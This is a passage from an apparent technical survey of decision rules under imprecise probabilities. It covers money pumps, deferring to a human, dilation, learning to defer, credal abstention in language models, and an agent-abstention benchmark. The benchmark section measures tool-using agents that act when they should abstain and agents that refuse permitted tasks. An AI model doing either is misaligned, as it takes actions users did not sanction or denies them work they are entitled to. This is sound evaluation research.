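Gamma-maximin recommends choosing "red" and "not red". The theories of Moss, Rinard and Sud can't explain strictly preferring both, because no distribution in the set supports both preferences. If a third of the marbles are blue, the options in each choice are tied, so these theories allow "red" and "not red". But raising the prize for blue slightly breaks the tie, and someone who strongly dislikes unknown odds would still choose "red". Seamus Bradley concludes that the same features that let these theories handle Elga's bets make them fail here.

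How serious this is depends on whether avoiding unknown odds is reasonable. Choosing "red" and "not red" has an expected total of 1 whatever the mixture of marbles, but some other pair of choices has a higher expected total unless exactly 30 marbles are blue.

The result is more worrying for a designer who wants a credal set to make an agent more cautious. If the migration agent identifies with one probability between 0.7 and 0.9, it behaves on that occasion exactly like a precise agent. It migrates if that probability is above 0.8, and the rest of the set does not make it more cautious.

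### Remembering what the agent turned down

An agent can also avoid money pumps by refusing to end up with anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Dynamic strong maximality works this way. It extends strong maximality, a rule for agents with incomplete preferences that Richard Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015).

Strong maximality excludes any option that is worse than another, and any option exactly as good as an excluded one. For an agent with a credal set, this is equivalent to ordinary maximality, because if option A is worse than option B, any option with the same expected utility as A under every distribution is also worse than B. The dynamic rule adds that the agent may not follow a plan that is worse than another permissible plan it could have followed earlier.

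This stops the pizza agent from swapping anchovy for mushroom, because it could have kept its pepperoni. The migration agent may book the migration, but it may not then pay 1 to cancel, because it could have done nothing for free. With Elga's bets, the agent may refuse A, but it must then take B, because taking both would have been better than taking neither.

If the agent knows all the offers in advance, it can neither accept a sure loss nor pass up a sure gain. Whichever plan it ends up following, no other plan available at the start was better at every probability in its credal set. The rule also always leaves it a permissible choice, because a plan that nothing beat at the start stays permissible while the agent follows it.

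An agent that remembers its past options can avoid the sure loss even when offers are unexpected, but it has to know which offers are coming to be sure of collecting the gain. Suppose the agent books the migration and only later learns that it can cancel for a fee of 1. It doesn't cancel, because it remembers that it could have done nothing for free. Now suppose it refuses A and is then unexpectedly offered B. The rule permits it to refuse B too, because taking both bets was never one of the plans it knew about.

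Elga's objection about Sally also applies to this rule, because the rule treats B differently depending on whether the agent has refused A. This has a practical drawback for the migration agent. After booking, it must go ahead with a migration that may have an expected value of −5, although a copy that took over the same booking from someone else could pay 1 to cancel. The rule protects the agent from exploitation here by forbidding it to pay to cancel, even though a cautious designer may want it to do exactly that.

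The agent keeps more of its imprecision than one that identifies with a single distribution. Before it books, it may either migrate or do nothing, and slightly improving one option does not make that option compulsory. The rule also never excludes an option that no other option beats. But once the agent has booked, it refuses to pay 1 to cancel, as a precise agent with a credence above 0.8 would. A designer who relied on the agent to stay neutral between two outcomes would have to make sure that it stayed neutral after its first choice too.

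The guarantee also holds for plans in which chance events occur between the agent's choices, but the proofs for those cases assume precise probabilities and allow only the agent's values to be incomplete. They don't cover an agent whose credal set changes as it learns.

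## When to ask a person or gather evidence first

An agent's credal set changes when it asks an engineer about the backup or runs a test on it, and either step costs something. Asking is therefore an action with an expected value of its own, like migrating and doing nothing. The engineer's review in the earlier example was never wrong. If it costs c instead of 8.5, and p is the probability that the backup is sound, it is worth

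10p − c.

A test restore with the same cost and reliability has the same value, so the calculation covers gathering evidence as well as deferring.

### Thresholds for asking

Doing nothing is worth 0 and migrating is worth 50p − 40, as before. The review is better than doing nothing when p is above c/10, and better than migrating when

10p − c > 50p − 40, that is, when p < 1 − c/40.

If a review has cost c, an agent with a precise credence should do nothing below c/10, migrate above 1 − c/40 and ask in between. When c is 1, the agent should ask at any credence from 0.1 to 0.975, and the upper figure is the threshold found earlier for the overnight check. As c rises, the two thresholds move toward each other and meet at 0.8 when c is 8. The answer is most valuable at that credence, where migrating and doing nothing tie, and it is worth 8 there, so a precise agent should never ask when c is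 higher.

The table applies these thresholds to the agent whose credences run from 0.7 to 0.9.

| Cost of review | Credences at which review is best | Gamma-maximin | Maximality and E-admissibility | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 to 0.925 | Review | Review | Review |
| 5 | 0.5 to 0.875 | Review | Review or migrate | Review |
| 7.5 | 0.75 to 0.8125 | Do nothing | Any of the three | Review |

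When the cost is below 4, review is best at every probability in the interval, so all of these rules except interval dominance select it, as does the inertia rule. Interval dominance still permits migrating until the cost falls below 2. At a cost of 5, review is worth between 2 and 4 and migrating between −5 and +5. Gamma-maximin selects review because its worst case is better. Maximality also permits migrating, which is better than review at a probability of 0.9, but it rules out doing nothing, which is worse than review throughout the interval. At a cost of 7.5, both thresholds lie inside the interval and maximality permits all three options. Above 8, review is not best at any probability, but maximality still permits it up to a cost of 9, as it did for the review that cost 8.5.

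The rules agree whenever the agent's whole interval falls between two neighbouring thresholds, so the choice of rule matters only when the interval crosses a threshold. A designer can therefore avoid much of the dispute. For example, if reviews cost 1, an agent with any interval between 0.1 and 0.975 should ask, and the designer doesn't have to decide how pessimistic it should be.

Under gamma-maximin, the agent acts as if its credence were p_min, because all three options are at their worst at the low end of the interval. It therefore asks only if p_min is above c/10. With an interval from 0.1 to 0.9, it asks only if c is below 1, although an agent with a precise credence of 0.5 would ask if c were below 5. With an interval from 0 to 1, it doesn't ask for any positive c. The agent that knows least about the backup is the least willing to ask about it, because in its worst case the backup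 is corrupt and the review only confirms that. Minimax regret doesn't have this problem. With an interval from 0 to 1 and c = 2, review falls short of the best option by at most 2, while doing nothing can fall short by 10.

### A reviewer who may be wrong

Suppose the engineer always approves a sound backup but also approves a corrupt one with probability f. If the agent follows the engineer's advice, the review is worth

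10p − 40f(1 − p) − c.

The review is better than migrating at once only if 40(1 − p)(1 − f) is greater than c. At a credence of 0.8, the review is worth 8(1 − f) − c, so a precise agent should not ask for it if c is greater than 8(1 − f). If the engineer misses a quarter of corrupt backups, that limit is 6.

The agent may not know f precisely either. Suppose the review costs 3, which made review the unanimous choice when the engineer was perfect. If f may be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.4, and any value of f can go with any value of p, the review is worth between −0.8 and +5.8. Gamma-maximin now selects doing nothing. Maximality permits all three actions, because migrating is better than review when p is 0.9 and f is 0.4. So an agent can be undecided about asking for the same reason it was undecided about migrating, and if it asks someone else about the engineer, it faces the same problem with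 that person's reliability.

Experience with the engineer can settle whether to ask. Suppose the agent starts with a credal set for f that runs from Beta(0.02, 1.98) to Beta(1.98, 0.02), the faster-learning set from the betting example, and has seen the engineer catch n corrupt backups without missing any. The highest value of f is then 1.98/(2 + n). A Gamma-maximin agent starts asking after four catches, when this value falls below a third, and all the rules in the table select review after six. With the slower set used in the betting experiments, from Beta(1, 99) to Beta(99, 1), the Gamma-maximin agent needs 198 catches. It may never see that many, because an agent that doesn't consult the engineer sees the engineer's work only if someone arranges it.

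### Evidence that widens the interval

So far the only drawback of asking has been the resources it uses, and for an agent with precise credences this is always so. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, set out a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967. If gathering evidence uses no resources and does not change what the outcomes are worth, an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by conditionalisation can never expect to do worse by looking at the evidence. As with option value, which is never negative, this is because an agent that looks can pick the best action for each message instead of one action for all of them.

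The theorem fails for some agents with credal sets because of dilation, the widening of a probability interval by new evidence, whatever the evidence turns out to be. Let F be the proposition that a fair coin landed heads, and let X be an unrelated proposition whose probability is somewhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone who knows both facts tells the agent whether F and X match, meaning that both are true or both are false. Write x for the probability of X. The probability of a match is

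0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5,

and the probability of F and X together is 0.5x. After hearing "match", the agent's probability of F is therefore 0.5x/0.5 = x. After hearing "no match" it is 1 − x. Either way, the agent's probability of F goes from exactly 0.5 to the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.9.

The agent can take a bet that wins 3 if F is true and loses 2 if F is false. Before the message, the bet's expected value is 0.5, so a Gamma-maximin agent takes it. After either message, its worst-case expected value is −1.5, so the agent refuses it. An agent that can foresee this values hearing the message at 0 and not hearing it at 0.5, so it would pay up to 0.5 to avoid hearing it. Bradley and Steele construct a similar case with marbles in two urns, where the agent would pay up to 1.

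A software agent could easily meet the same problem. Suppose its credence that the backup is sound is exactly 0.85, so migrating has an expected value of 2.5. A validation tool that is never wrong prints a 0 or a 1, but the documentation is missing, so the probability that 1 means "sound" could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. After either output, the agent's credence that the backup is sound ranges from 0.39 to 0.98. Because it can't interpret the output, a Gamma-maximin agent that was ready to migrate now values migrating at about −21 and stops.

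The arithmetic is correct, and the wider interval fairly describes what the agent knows. After seeing the output, the agent has to understand the tool to judge whether the backup is sound, and it knows little about the tool. But it now knows what to ask. If it learns what the output means, it can migrate only when the backup is sound, which is worth 8.5 on average. At a credence of 0.85, finding out from the vendor is therefore worth up to 6 to the agent.

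Maximality handles free evidence somewhat better. After either message about the coin, it permits the agent to bet or to refuse, so the agent can't say in advance what hearing the message is worth. If x is 0.9, the bet is worth 2.5 after a match and −1.5 otherwise, and the value of listening could be −0.75, 0, 0.5 or 1.25, depending on which messages the agent would bet after. Bradley and Steele compare such ranges and count one option as better under a distribution only if its whole range is higher. They prove that maximality, applied in this way, never forbids an agent to accept free evidence. The actions with the highest expected value under any one distribution are always permitted, and by Good's theorem an agent that took those actions would do at least as well, under that distribution, by listening. Maximality may still permit the agent to pay to avoid the evidence.

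Bradley and Steele think no plausible rule can do better than this. A designer who uses maximality can add an instruction to accept free evidence without breaking the rule. But the instruction helps little if the designer also resolves indecision cautiously. An agent that follows the inertia rule refuses the bet whichever message it receives. If it foresees this, not listening is better by 0.5 under every distribution in its set, so it too must pay to avoid the message.

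### Planning before the message arrives

One reply is that the agent should choose its plan before it hears any message. The plan "bet, whatever the message" is worth 0.5 under every distribution in the set, and no other plan has a better worst case. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern defend ignoring even relevant information in some such cases.

Grünwald and Halpern's later paper, *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014), explains why the plan and the later choice differ. Suppose a quantity is 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0, and the agent must predict it after seeing a signal, without knowing anything about how the two are related. The plan with the best worst case is to predict 1 whatever the signal, which is wrong a third of the time. After seeing either signal, however, the agent can't rule out any probability that the quantity is 1, so its best worst-case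 choice is to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time. The agent knows beforehand that it will change its mind.

Grünwald and Halpern treat planning in advance and updating on the signal as the right answers to two different games. If an opponent picks a distribution from the credal set before the signal appears, the agent's best defence is to follow its advance plan. If the opponent picks after seeing the signal, the agent should update and then assume the worst case. An agent is inconsistent only if it switches between the two games.

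This is useful advice for the agent with the validation tool. The tool's developers decided long ago what 1 means, so nothing can change the facts after the output appears, and the agent should migrate as planned. It would be different if an attacker could read the output and then decide whether to tamper with the backup. But planning requires the agent to foresee the message and keep to its plan even when its updated credences favour something else, which Elga argued rationality can't require. Ignoring the message isn't always the best plan, either. Grünwald and Halpern give a variant of the Monty Hall problem in which the best plan uses the information but differs from what updating on it would recommend.

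Another way to restore consistency is to enlarge the credal set until it is rectangular, a condition Grünwald and Halpern take from Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by taking the probabilities of the messages from one member and the probabilities given each message from any member, possibly a different one for each message. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set is rectangular, choosing by the worst case after each message also gives a plan that was best in advance.

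The set in the coin example is not rectangular, because if F has a probability of 0.1 after a match, it must have a probability of 0.9 after a mismatch. The rectangular version adds a distribution in which F has a probability of 0.1 after both messages, and so 0.1 before them. An agent with the rectangular set refuses the bet from the start. It is consistent, but only because it has stopped believing that the coin is fair, and it gives up 0.5 that the original evidence supported.

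A different updating rule might avoid dilation. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one reason to explore rules that can narrow an interval whatever the agent learns, and it identifies conditions under which updating each distribution separately can't do this. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) finds such narrowing just as strange as dilation, because if every possible message would rule out the same probabilities, the agent could apparently have ruled them out without hearing any message.

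An agent with precise credences can also have this problem. Good assumed that the agent is certain it will update by conditionalisation. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that there are good reasons to be unsure of this, and that an agent who is unsure can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information.

People don't seem to respond to dilation as a worst-case rule predicts. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, had people bet on an urn with known odds after receiving a message that might or might not be true, depending on a draw from an urn with unknown odds. The rule predicts that people who dislike ambiguity will value their bets less after the message, but they did not change their valuations. Those who liked ambiguity raised theirs substantially. Kops and Pasichnichenko, in *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity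 aversion*, found that information could have a negative value when it made hedging impossible, and that this was related to dislike of ambiguity. Information of doubtful reliability did not have this effect, which fits the earlier result. Many people may disregard a message they can't interpret, as the advance plan recommends.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

The migration is a single decision with known payoffs. An agent that works for years in an unfamiliar environment also has to learn when to ask for help, and it can't learn this by trial and error if some errors are permanent. The pessimistic agent with a mentor was one answer, but it needs a prior over models of the world and a way to update it.

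*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use the prior. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, which the agent never observes. The agent's score is the product of these probabilities over all steps, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole period. Its regret is the mentor's score minus its own.

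An assumption called "local generalization" lets the agent learn from one situation about another. Under this assumption, doing in situation x what the mentor would do in situation x′ raises the risk by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a fixed number.

Even with this assumption, the agent can't be safe in general without constant supervision. Suppose there are 10,000 types of situation, each with its own correct action, and learning about one type doesn't help with the others. If the agent faces a million situations and asks 1,000 times, it has to guess for at least 9,000 types and gets about half of them wrong. If L is 1 and the situations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk per step is only about 1 in 90,000, but the agent's chance of getting through all million steps is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have got through. Plaut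 and colleagues prove that whenever the share of steps at which an agent asks falls toward zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1.

The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in problems without catastrophes. For some of these classes, the proof also requires that situations not be too concentrated in one place. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. Before acting on a policy's suggestion, it also checks whether it has seen the mentor take that action in a similar situation, and asks if it hasn't. The random questions limit how often the agent makes mistakes, and the similarity check limits how bad each mistake can be.

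This check resembles a worst-case rule because, under local generalization, distance bounds the extra risk. It requires only a distance measure and a cutoff, not a credal set.

With this method, both the total regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. If n numbers describe each situation, regret falls roughly as T to the power −1/(2n + 1), and the number of questions grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million steps with n = 1 give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With n = 10, regret is about 0.5 and the agent asks at 72% of steps. The guarantee shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it allows an agent in a complicated environment to ask almost constantly for a very long time.

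An agent that achieves nothing can easily avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must earn rewards in an environment that is never reset. Such an agent might face two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and no agent can tell which is which without help. The paper proves that, with a mentor and local generalization, an agent's average reward can approach the mentor's while the share of steps at which it asks for help falls to zero.

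Their comparison is stricter than a common one that judges an agent only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up. An agent that has already ruined everything meets that weaker standard perfectly, since none of its actions can make a difference. Plaut and colleagues note that the reward guarantees for Cohen and Hutter's agent are of this weaker kind. Earlier results by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy met the stricter standard, but only when the number of situations was finite, so the agent could eventually ask about every one. Kosoy's agent can do better than a mentor who always acts safely and sometimes acts optimally, whereas the new guarantee is only that the agent's performance will approach the mentor's.

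Progress is again slow when situations are complicated. The average shortfall per step decreases roughly as T to the power −1/(2n + 2), so with n = 10, halving it takes about four million times as many steps. The theory also counts questions without including a cost c for asking them, and it assumes that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. It therefore leaves out the cost of waiting an hour for an engineer to reply.

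### Learning to defer

In research on learning to defer, a system learns from past cases both to answer and to decide which cases to pass to an expert, and each expert has its own error rate and fee. Designers want to minimise the combined loss from errors and fees, but this is hard to do directly, so they train the system on a smoother substitute. The guarantees concern whether a system that does well on the substitute also does well on the real loss.

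*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) proves several such guarantees for systems with more than one expert. Bayes-consistency means that minimising the substitute over all possible models gives the best possible routing. H-consistency bounds are stronger, and apply to the limited family of models that a designer trains. They limit how far a nearly optimal result on the substitute can be from the best real result. Another guarantee covers the case where some model in the family would have no loss. The results hold whether the designer trains the predictor and the router together or adds a router to an existing predictor.

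Adding experts can make such a system worse. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) studies how a larger pool can leave the system's own classifier poorly trained. It proposes a method that identifies the best expert for each case and picks the better of that expert and the classifier. The proof needs a condition on the experts, which holds, for example, if each always gives its own fixed label. The method also estimates the best expert's accuracy, which the migration agent lacked when it didn't know f. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies systems that learn while running and whose experts change.

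Consistency guarantees of this kind describe the result of training on unlimited data from a stable source. In that limit, the agent knows p and f for each case as well as its information allows, its intervals have shrunk to points, and the precise thresholds apply. An agent that has seen an engineer check three backups is far from that limit. If a review costs 3, the agent would still do nothing under Gamma-maximin and would ask under minimax regret.

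## Credal abstention in language models and tool-using agents

The migration agent's interval of 0.7 to 0.9 came from a person's judgement. A language model usually produces a single probability distribution over its possible answers. To give it a credal set, engineers must decide which other distributions to include. That decision determines how wide the intervals are and so affects when the model abstains.

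### Where a model's interval comes from

One way to get a probability interval for an answer is to train several versions of a model on the same data and take the lowest and highest probabilities they give it. Training a whole language model several times takes a lot of compute, so Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin leave the model unchanged and train five small add-ons called LoRA adapters (*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, 2026). The adapters differ in size, learning rate, sample of training data and the parts of the model they modify. If they give an answer probabilities of 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, its interval runs from 0.7 to 0.9. The usual practice of averaging them gives 0.81, the same result as if all five had given 0.81.

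Another method is to prompt a model to state a lower and an upper probability, as Yang and colleagues did in work that Manchingal and colleagues cite. This needs no training, but *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that stated probabilities can depend on the wording of the prompt.

A likelihood cut-off, which works like Alpha Cut in the betting experiments, ties the interval more closely to the evidence. Suppose 170 of 200 similar backups were sound. A probability of 0.85 fits these records best, and the agent keeps every probability whose likelihood is at least α times that of 0.85. With α = 0.5, the interval runs from 0.82 to 0.88, and even a Gamma-maximin agent migrates. With the same records and payoffs but α = 0.15, which gives an interval close to a conventional 95% confidence interval, it runs from 0.797 to 0.895, and the agent abstains.

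Löhr and colleagues use such a cut-off for neural networks. Each training example counts as evidence in proportion to its similarity to the new case, so an unfamiliar case has little evidence and a wide interval. They criticise sets built from ensembles because their width depends more on the training procedure than on the case at hand. When they tested networks on increasingly corrupted images of blood cells, the sets from their own method grew substantially as accuracy fell, while those from the earlier credal methods hardly grew. But someone still has to choose α and the measure of similarity, so the method doesn't remove the arbitrariness Carr complained about.

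### Committing to an answer

Manchingal and colleagues use interval dominance to decide when a model should answer. The model gives a single answer if that answer dominates all the others, and otherwise returns every answer that no other answer dominates.

In a multiple-choice test, the rule applies to the first token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. Open-ended questions are harder because the adapters may give the same answer in different words. In one example, the model reads a passage about the festival of Diwali and must say what families make for it. The adapters' probabilities for the opening token "special" range from 0.029 to 0.938, mainly because some adapters are more likely to start with a capital letter. The rule leaves four possible opening tokens, so the model can't commit to one.

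The method therefore also writes out the most likely complete answers and uses each adapter to check whether they mean the same thing. In this example, every adapter rates the five answers, which include "special food" and "special holiday meals", as equivalent. Their combined probability is at least 0.776, so each adapter gives at most 0.224 to answers that the search never wrote out. The method allows for the possibility that all of this remaining probability belongs to a rival answer. Since 0.776 is greater than 0.224, the model commits to its answer, which is correct.

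Manchingal and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the results for two 500-question multiple-choice tests, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. The last column gives the accuracy from averaging the same adapters and answering the same number of questions, starting with those where the average is least uncertain.

| Test | Model | Share committed | Accuracy when committed | Accuracy of averaged adapters |
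|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| OpenBookQA | Gemma-2-9B | 86.4% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| OpenBookQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 90.6% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-8B | 73.4% | 90.5% | 88.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2-9B | 88.2% | 93.4% | 92.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-7B | 89.2% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

The models committed to an answer on 73–91% of questions. The paper's summary gives their accuracy as 89–98%, with the low end slightly below that in the detailed results. The credal rule beats the averaged adapters by at most 1.7 percentage points, so most of the accuracy comes from using five adapters and answering only the easier questions.

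The models committed to an answer less often when the researchers tampered with the evidence. OpenBookQA supplies a supporting fact with each question. When the researchers replaced that fact on a paired set of 500 questions, the commitment rate fell from 87–92% to 65–71%, while 89–96% of the committed answers were still correct.

The effect was larger on CoQA, where the model gives free-form answers based on a passage. With the right passage, the models committed to an answer on 31–48% of 250 questions and were correct 91–96% of the time. With the wrong passage, they committed on only 4–8%, and just 11 of those 37 answers across the three models were correct. All five adapters share one underlying model and read the same misleading passage, so they can agree on a wrong answer, which a rule based on their disagreement cannot detect.

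The models can also abstain for reasons unrelated to the evidence. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, they committed to an answer on only 1–6% of questions when they had a relevant passage, although their best answers were right 76–86% of the time. They abstained so often because only one adapter had learned to write answers in lower case, and because the search left most of the probability unexplored.

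### The threshold in a rule without one

When there are only two possible answers, the rule from Manchingal and colleagues has a threshold of 0.5, although they present it as having no threshold to tune. The upper probability of one answer is 1 minus the lower probability of the other, so an answer dominates only if its lower probability is above 0.5. With more answers, the rule can choose one whose lower probability is slightly below 0.5, but this rarely affects the outcome. On 2,250 open-ended questions, the rule gave a different decision from a cut-off of 0.5 only nine times.

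In the migration example, the agent's credence that the backup is sound ranges from 0.7 to 0.9. Under this rule, the agent would therefore commit to "the backup is sound", even though migrating is worthwhile only if the probability is above 0.8. The rule selects the most probable answer but does not account for the consequences of acting on it if it is wrong.

A cost-sensitive version corrects this. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −κ and abstaining 0, Gamma-maximin commits to an answer when its lower probability is at least κ/(1 + κ). For the migration, κ is 4, which gives the usual cut-off of 0.8. The table shows this version's results for Llama on CoQA with the right passages. The last column gives the average utility per question if the true κ is 4.

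| Cut-off for the lower probability | Share answered | Accuracy | Average utility when κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 54% | 93% | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 40% | 95% | 0.30 |
| 0.67 | 28% | 97% | 0.24 |
| 0.80 | 16% | 100% | 0.16 |

The model earns the least with the cut-off that Gamma-maximin prescribes for these stakes, and the same is true for Gemma and Qwen. The lower probabilities understate accuracy so much that answers meeting a cut-off of 0.5 are right 95% of the time. As in the betting game, wide sets make the agent pass up safe gains.

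The higher cut-off might still do better overall if wrong passages are common. When given wrong passages, Llama gave nine answers under the original rule and seven were wrong, for an average utility of about −0.10 per question. Even if a cut-off of 0.8 would have prevented all nine answers, it does better overall only if more than half of the passages are wrong. For Qwen, which made more errors, the higher cut-off does better once about one passage in seven is wrong.

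The number of adapters is a second hidden setting. Manchingal and colleagues prove that adding an adapter can only widen the intervals and enlarge the set of surviving answers, because a new adapter can extend the range of probabilities given to an answer but can't narrow it. On a separate set of CoQA questions, Llama committed to an opening token 38.6% of the time with two adapters and 26.6% with five.

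The proof holds for a fixed list of answers. When the model compares meanings, a new adapter also changes which answers the search finds and how it groups them. In a test of this setting, Llama's commitment rate fell only from 43.4% to 40.8% as the number of adapters rose from two to five. But Manchingal and colleagues stopped at five because of limited computing resources, which have no bearing on whether an answer is right. An engineer who trained fifty very different adapters could make the model abstain far more often on the same evidence.

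Intervals can also be too narrow to contain a model's actual accuracy. The researchers grouped multiple-choice questions by the midpoint of the chosen answer's interval, then compared each group's average interval with its accuracy. Accuracy fell inside the interval in 24 of 30 groups. In the other six, mostly groups of the most confident answers, it fell below the lower end. For example, Gemma's most confident group on ARC-Challenge had an average interval of 0.97–1.00 but an accuracy of 95%. An agent with a cut-off of 0.96 would act on such answers when it should abstain.

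### Separating risk from ignorance

Löhr and colleagues give the designer two parameters. The cut-off α sets the size of the credal set, and τ sets how much the agent concentrates on bad outcomes. The agent judges an option by its average result in the worst fraction τ of cases, using the distribution in the set that makes this average lowest. If τ is 1, the average covers all cases and the rule is ordinary Gamma-maximin. If α is 1, the set shrinks to a single estimate and only the aversion to bad outcomes remains.

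Suppose the agent knows that the backup is sound with probability 0.9. Migrating is worth +5 on average, so an agent with τ = 1 migrates. An agent with τ = 0.2 looks only at the worst fifth of cases. Half of these are data losses and half are successes, and they average −15, so it abstains. It would migrate only if the probability were above 0.96. By contrast, an agent with τ = 1 and the interval from 0.7 to 0.9 abstains because it doesn't know the probability, and better evidence could change its decision.

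A designer can therefore tell which parameter is making an agent cautious by supplying more evidence and seeing whether the agent starts to act. For the migration, however, τ should probably be 1. If the utility of −40 already includes everything bad about losing the data, a lower τ counts the loss twice.

Löhr and colleagues tested their method on tissue images and measured the average loss in the worst 1%, 5% and 20% of cases. It matched or beat the other risk-averse methods at every level of image corruption. Its average loss over all cases was slightly higher on clean images and lower on badly corrupted ones.

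### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction also produces sets, but they contain possible answers instead of probability distributions. An engineer collects questions with known answers and records the probability that the system gave to each right answer. The engineer then picks a cut-off low enough that about 95%, say, of these probabilities are above it. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose probability is above the cut-off. If the new questions come from the same source as the old ones, the set will contain the right answer at least 95% of the time.

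The 95% guarantee applies to all questions taken together, so it may not hold for those where the set contains a single answer. If half of the sets listed every option, they would always include the right one, and the other half could miss it 10% of the time without bringing the overall rate below 95%. An agent that acts whenever one answer remains may therefore be wrong in more than 5% of the cases where it acts.

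Wang and colleagues use conformal sets to decide when a group of language models should pass a question to a person. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate a multiple-choice question for four rounds, giving a probability for each option in each round. The system averages these probabilities and uses them to form the conformal set. It acts if the set contains one option, passes the question to a person with a shortlist if it contains several, and requests a full review if it is empty.

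The size of these sets depends on how often the models were confidently wrong in the past. After the last round, the set for an engineering question includes every option with an average probability of at least 0.005, and it contains 3.8 of the ten options on average. For mathematics the cut-off is 0.26, and the set nearly always has one member. A conformal set can therefore correct for errors that all the models share, if the models made similar errors on the calibration questions. An ensemble's intervals can't do this, because they reflect only disagreement among the models.

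In eight subjects, the models all ended up agreeing on a wrong answer to 586 of 4,158 questions and on the right answer to 3,434. Wang and colleagues compared the conformal sets with simpler rules on these questions.

| Rule for passing a question on | Unanimous wrong answers flagged | Unanimous right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal set has several options | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Highest probability is below 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
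| Highest probability is below a tuned cut-off | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Entropy is above a tuned cut-off | 80.0% | 35.1% |

Compared with the fixed cut-off of 0.95, the conformal rule catches about 15 more errors but flags about 175 more right answers. Assuming the reviewer always finds the right answer, the extra reviews are worthwhile only if preventing one error is worth more than 13 reviews. Raising the fixed cut-off would also catch more errors, so the comparison doesn't show that either method is better in general. Wang and colleagues describe the simple rules as competitive, and see the conformal sets' advantages as their guarantee and the shortlist they give the reviewer.

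The guarantee doesn't take the stakes into account. In mathematics, the conformal sets flagged only 11% of the unanimous wrong answers, because the models were already right nearly 95% of the time and the target allowed the remaining errors. In law, they flagged 97.5% of the wrong answers but also 96% of the right ones. The guarantee also fails if the agent moves to an unfamiliar kind of database, or if it stops the debate as soon as only one option remains.

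### Which kind of help to seek

An agent can't tell from a set of several answers whether to collect data or ask a person. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two cases in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*. Their system reads a text and first estimates features that people can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. Several small predictors estimate each feature, and the lowest and highest estimates are the ends of that feature's interval. A separate output estimates how ambiguous the text is.

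If the predictors disagree about a clear text, the system needs more training data. If they agree that a text is ambiguous, a person should look at it. The system abstains when both problems occur and acts when neither does. On restaurant reviews, one version's ambiguity estimate correlated at 0.74 with disagreement among human annotators, as expected, because the researchers trained it to predict that disagreement. The predictors' disagreement correlated with errors at only 0.25, so a designer could not rely on it alone to find the cases that need more data.

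### Agents that act too soon

A tool-using agent can do damage before it gives an answer. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents know when not to act, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments with tools such as email, files and bank transfers. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other task has a single change that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask a question. For example, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a document, but the official registry lists the 2025 version as the approved one.

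An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts in the first task and abstains in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. If the task involves changing something, the researchers read the agent's final message and also check the log for the critical action. They tested 17 models.

| Model | Acts when it should | Abstains when it should | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
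| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1% | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 65.6% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 69.8% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.9% | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| GLM-5 | 82.5% | 61.8% | 47.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 78.3% | 59.5% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 63.1% | 42.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 83.8% | 50.1% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.4% | 52.1% | 41.4% |
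| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 60.7% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.0% | 42.8% | 36.9% |
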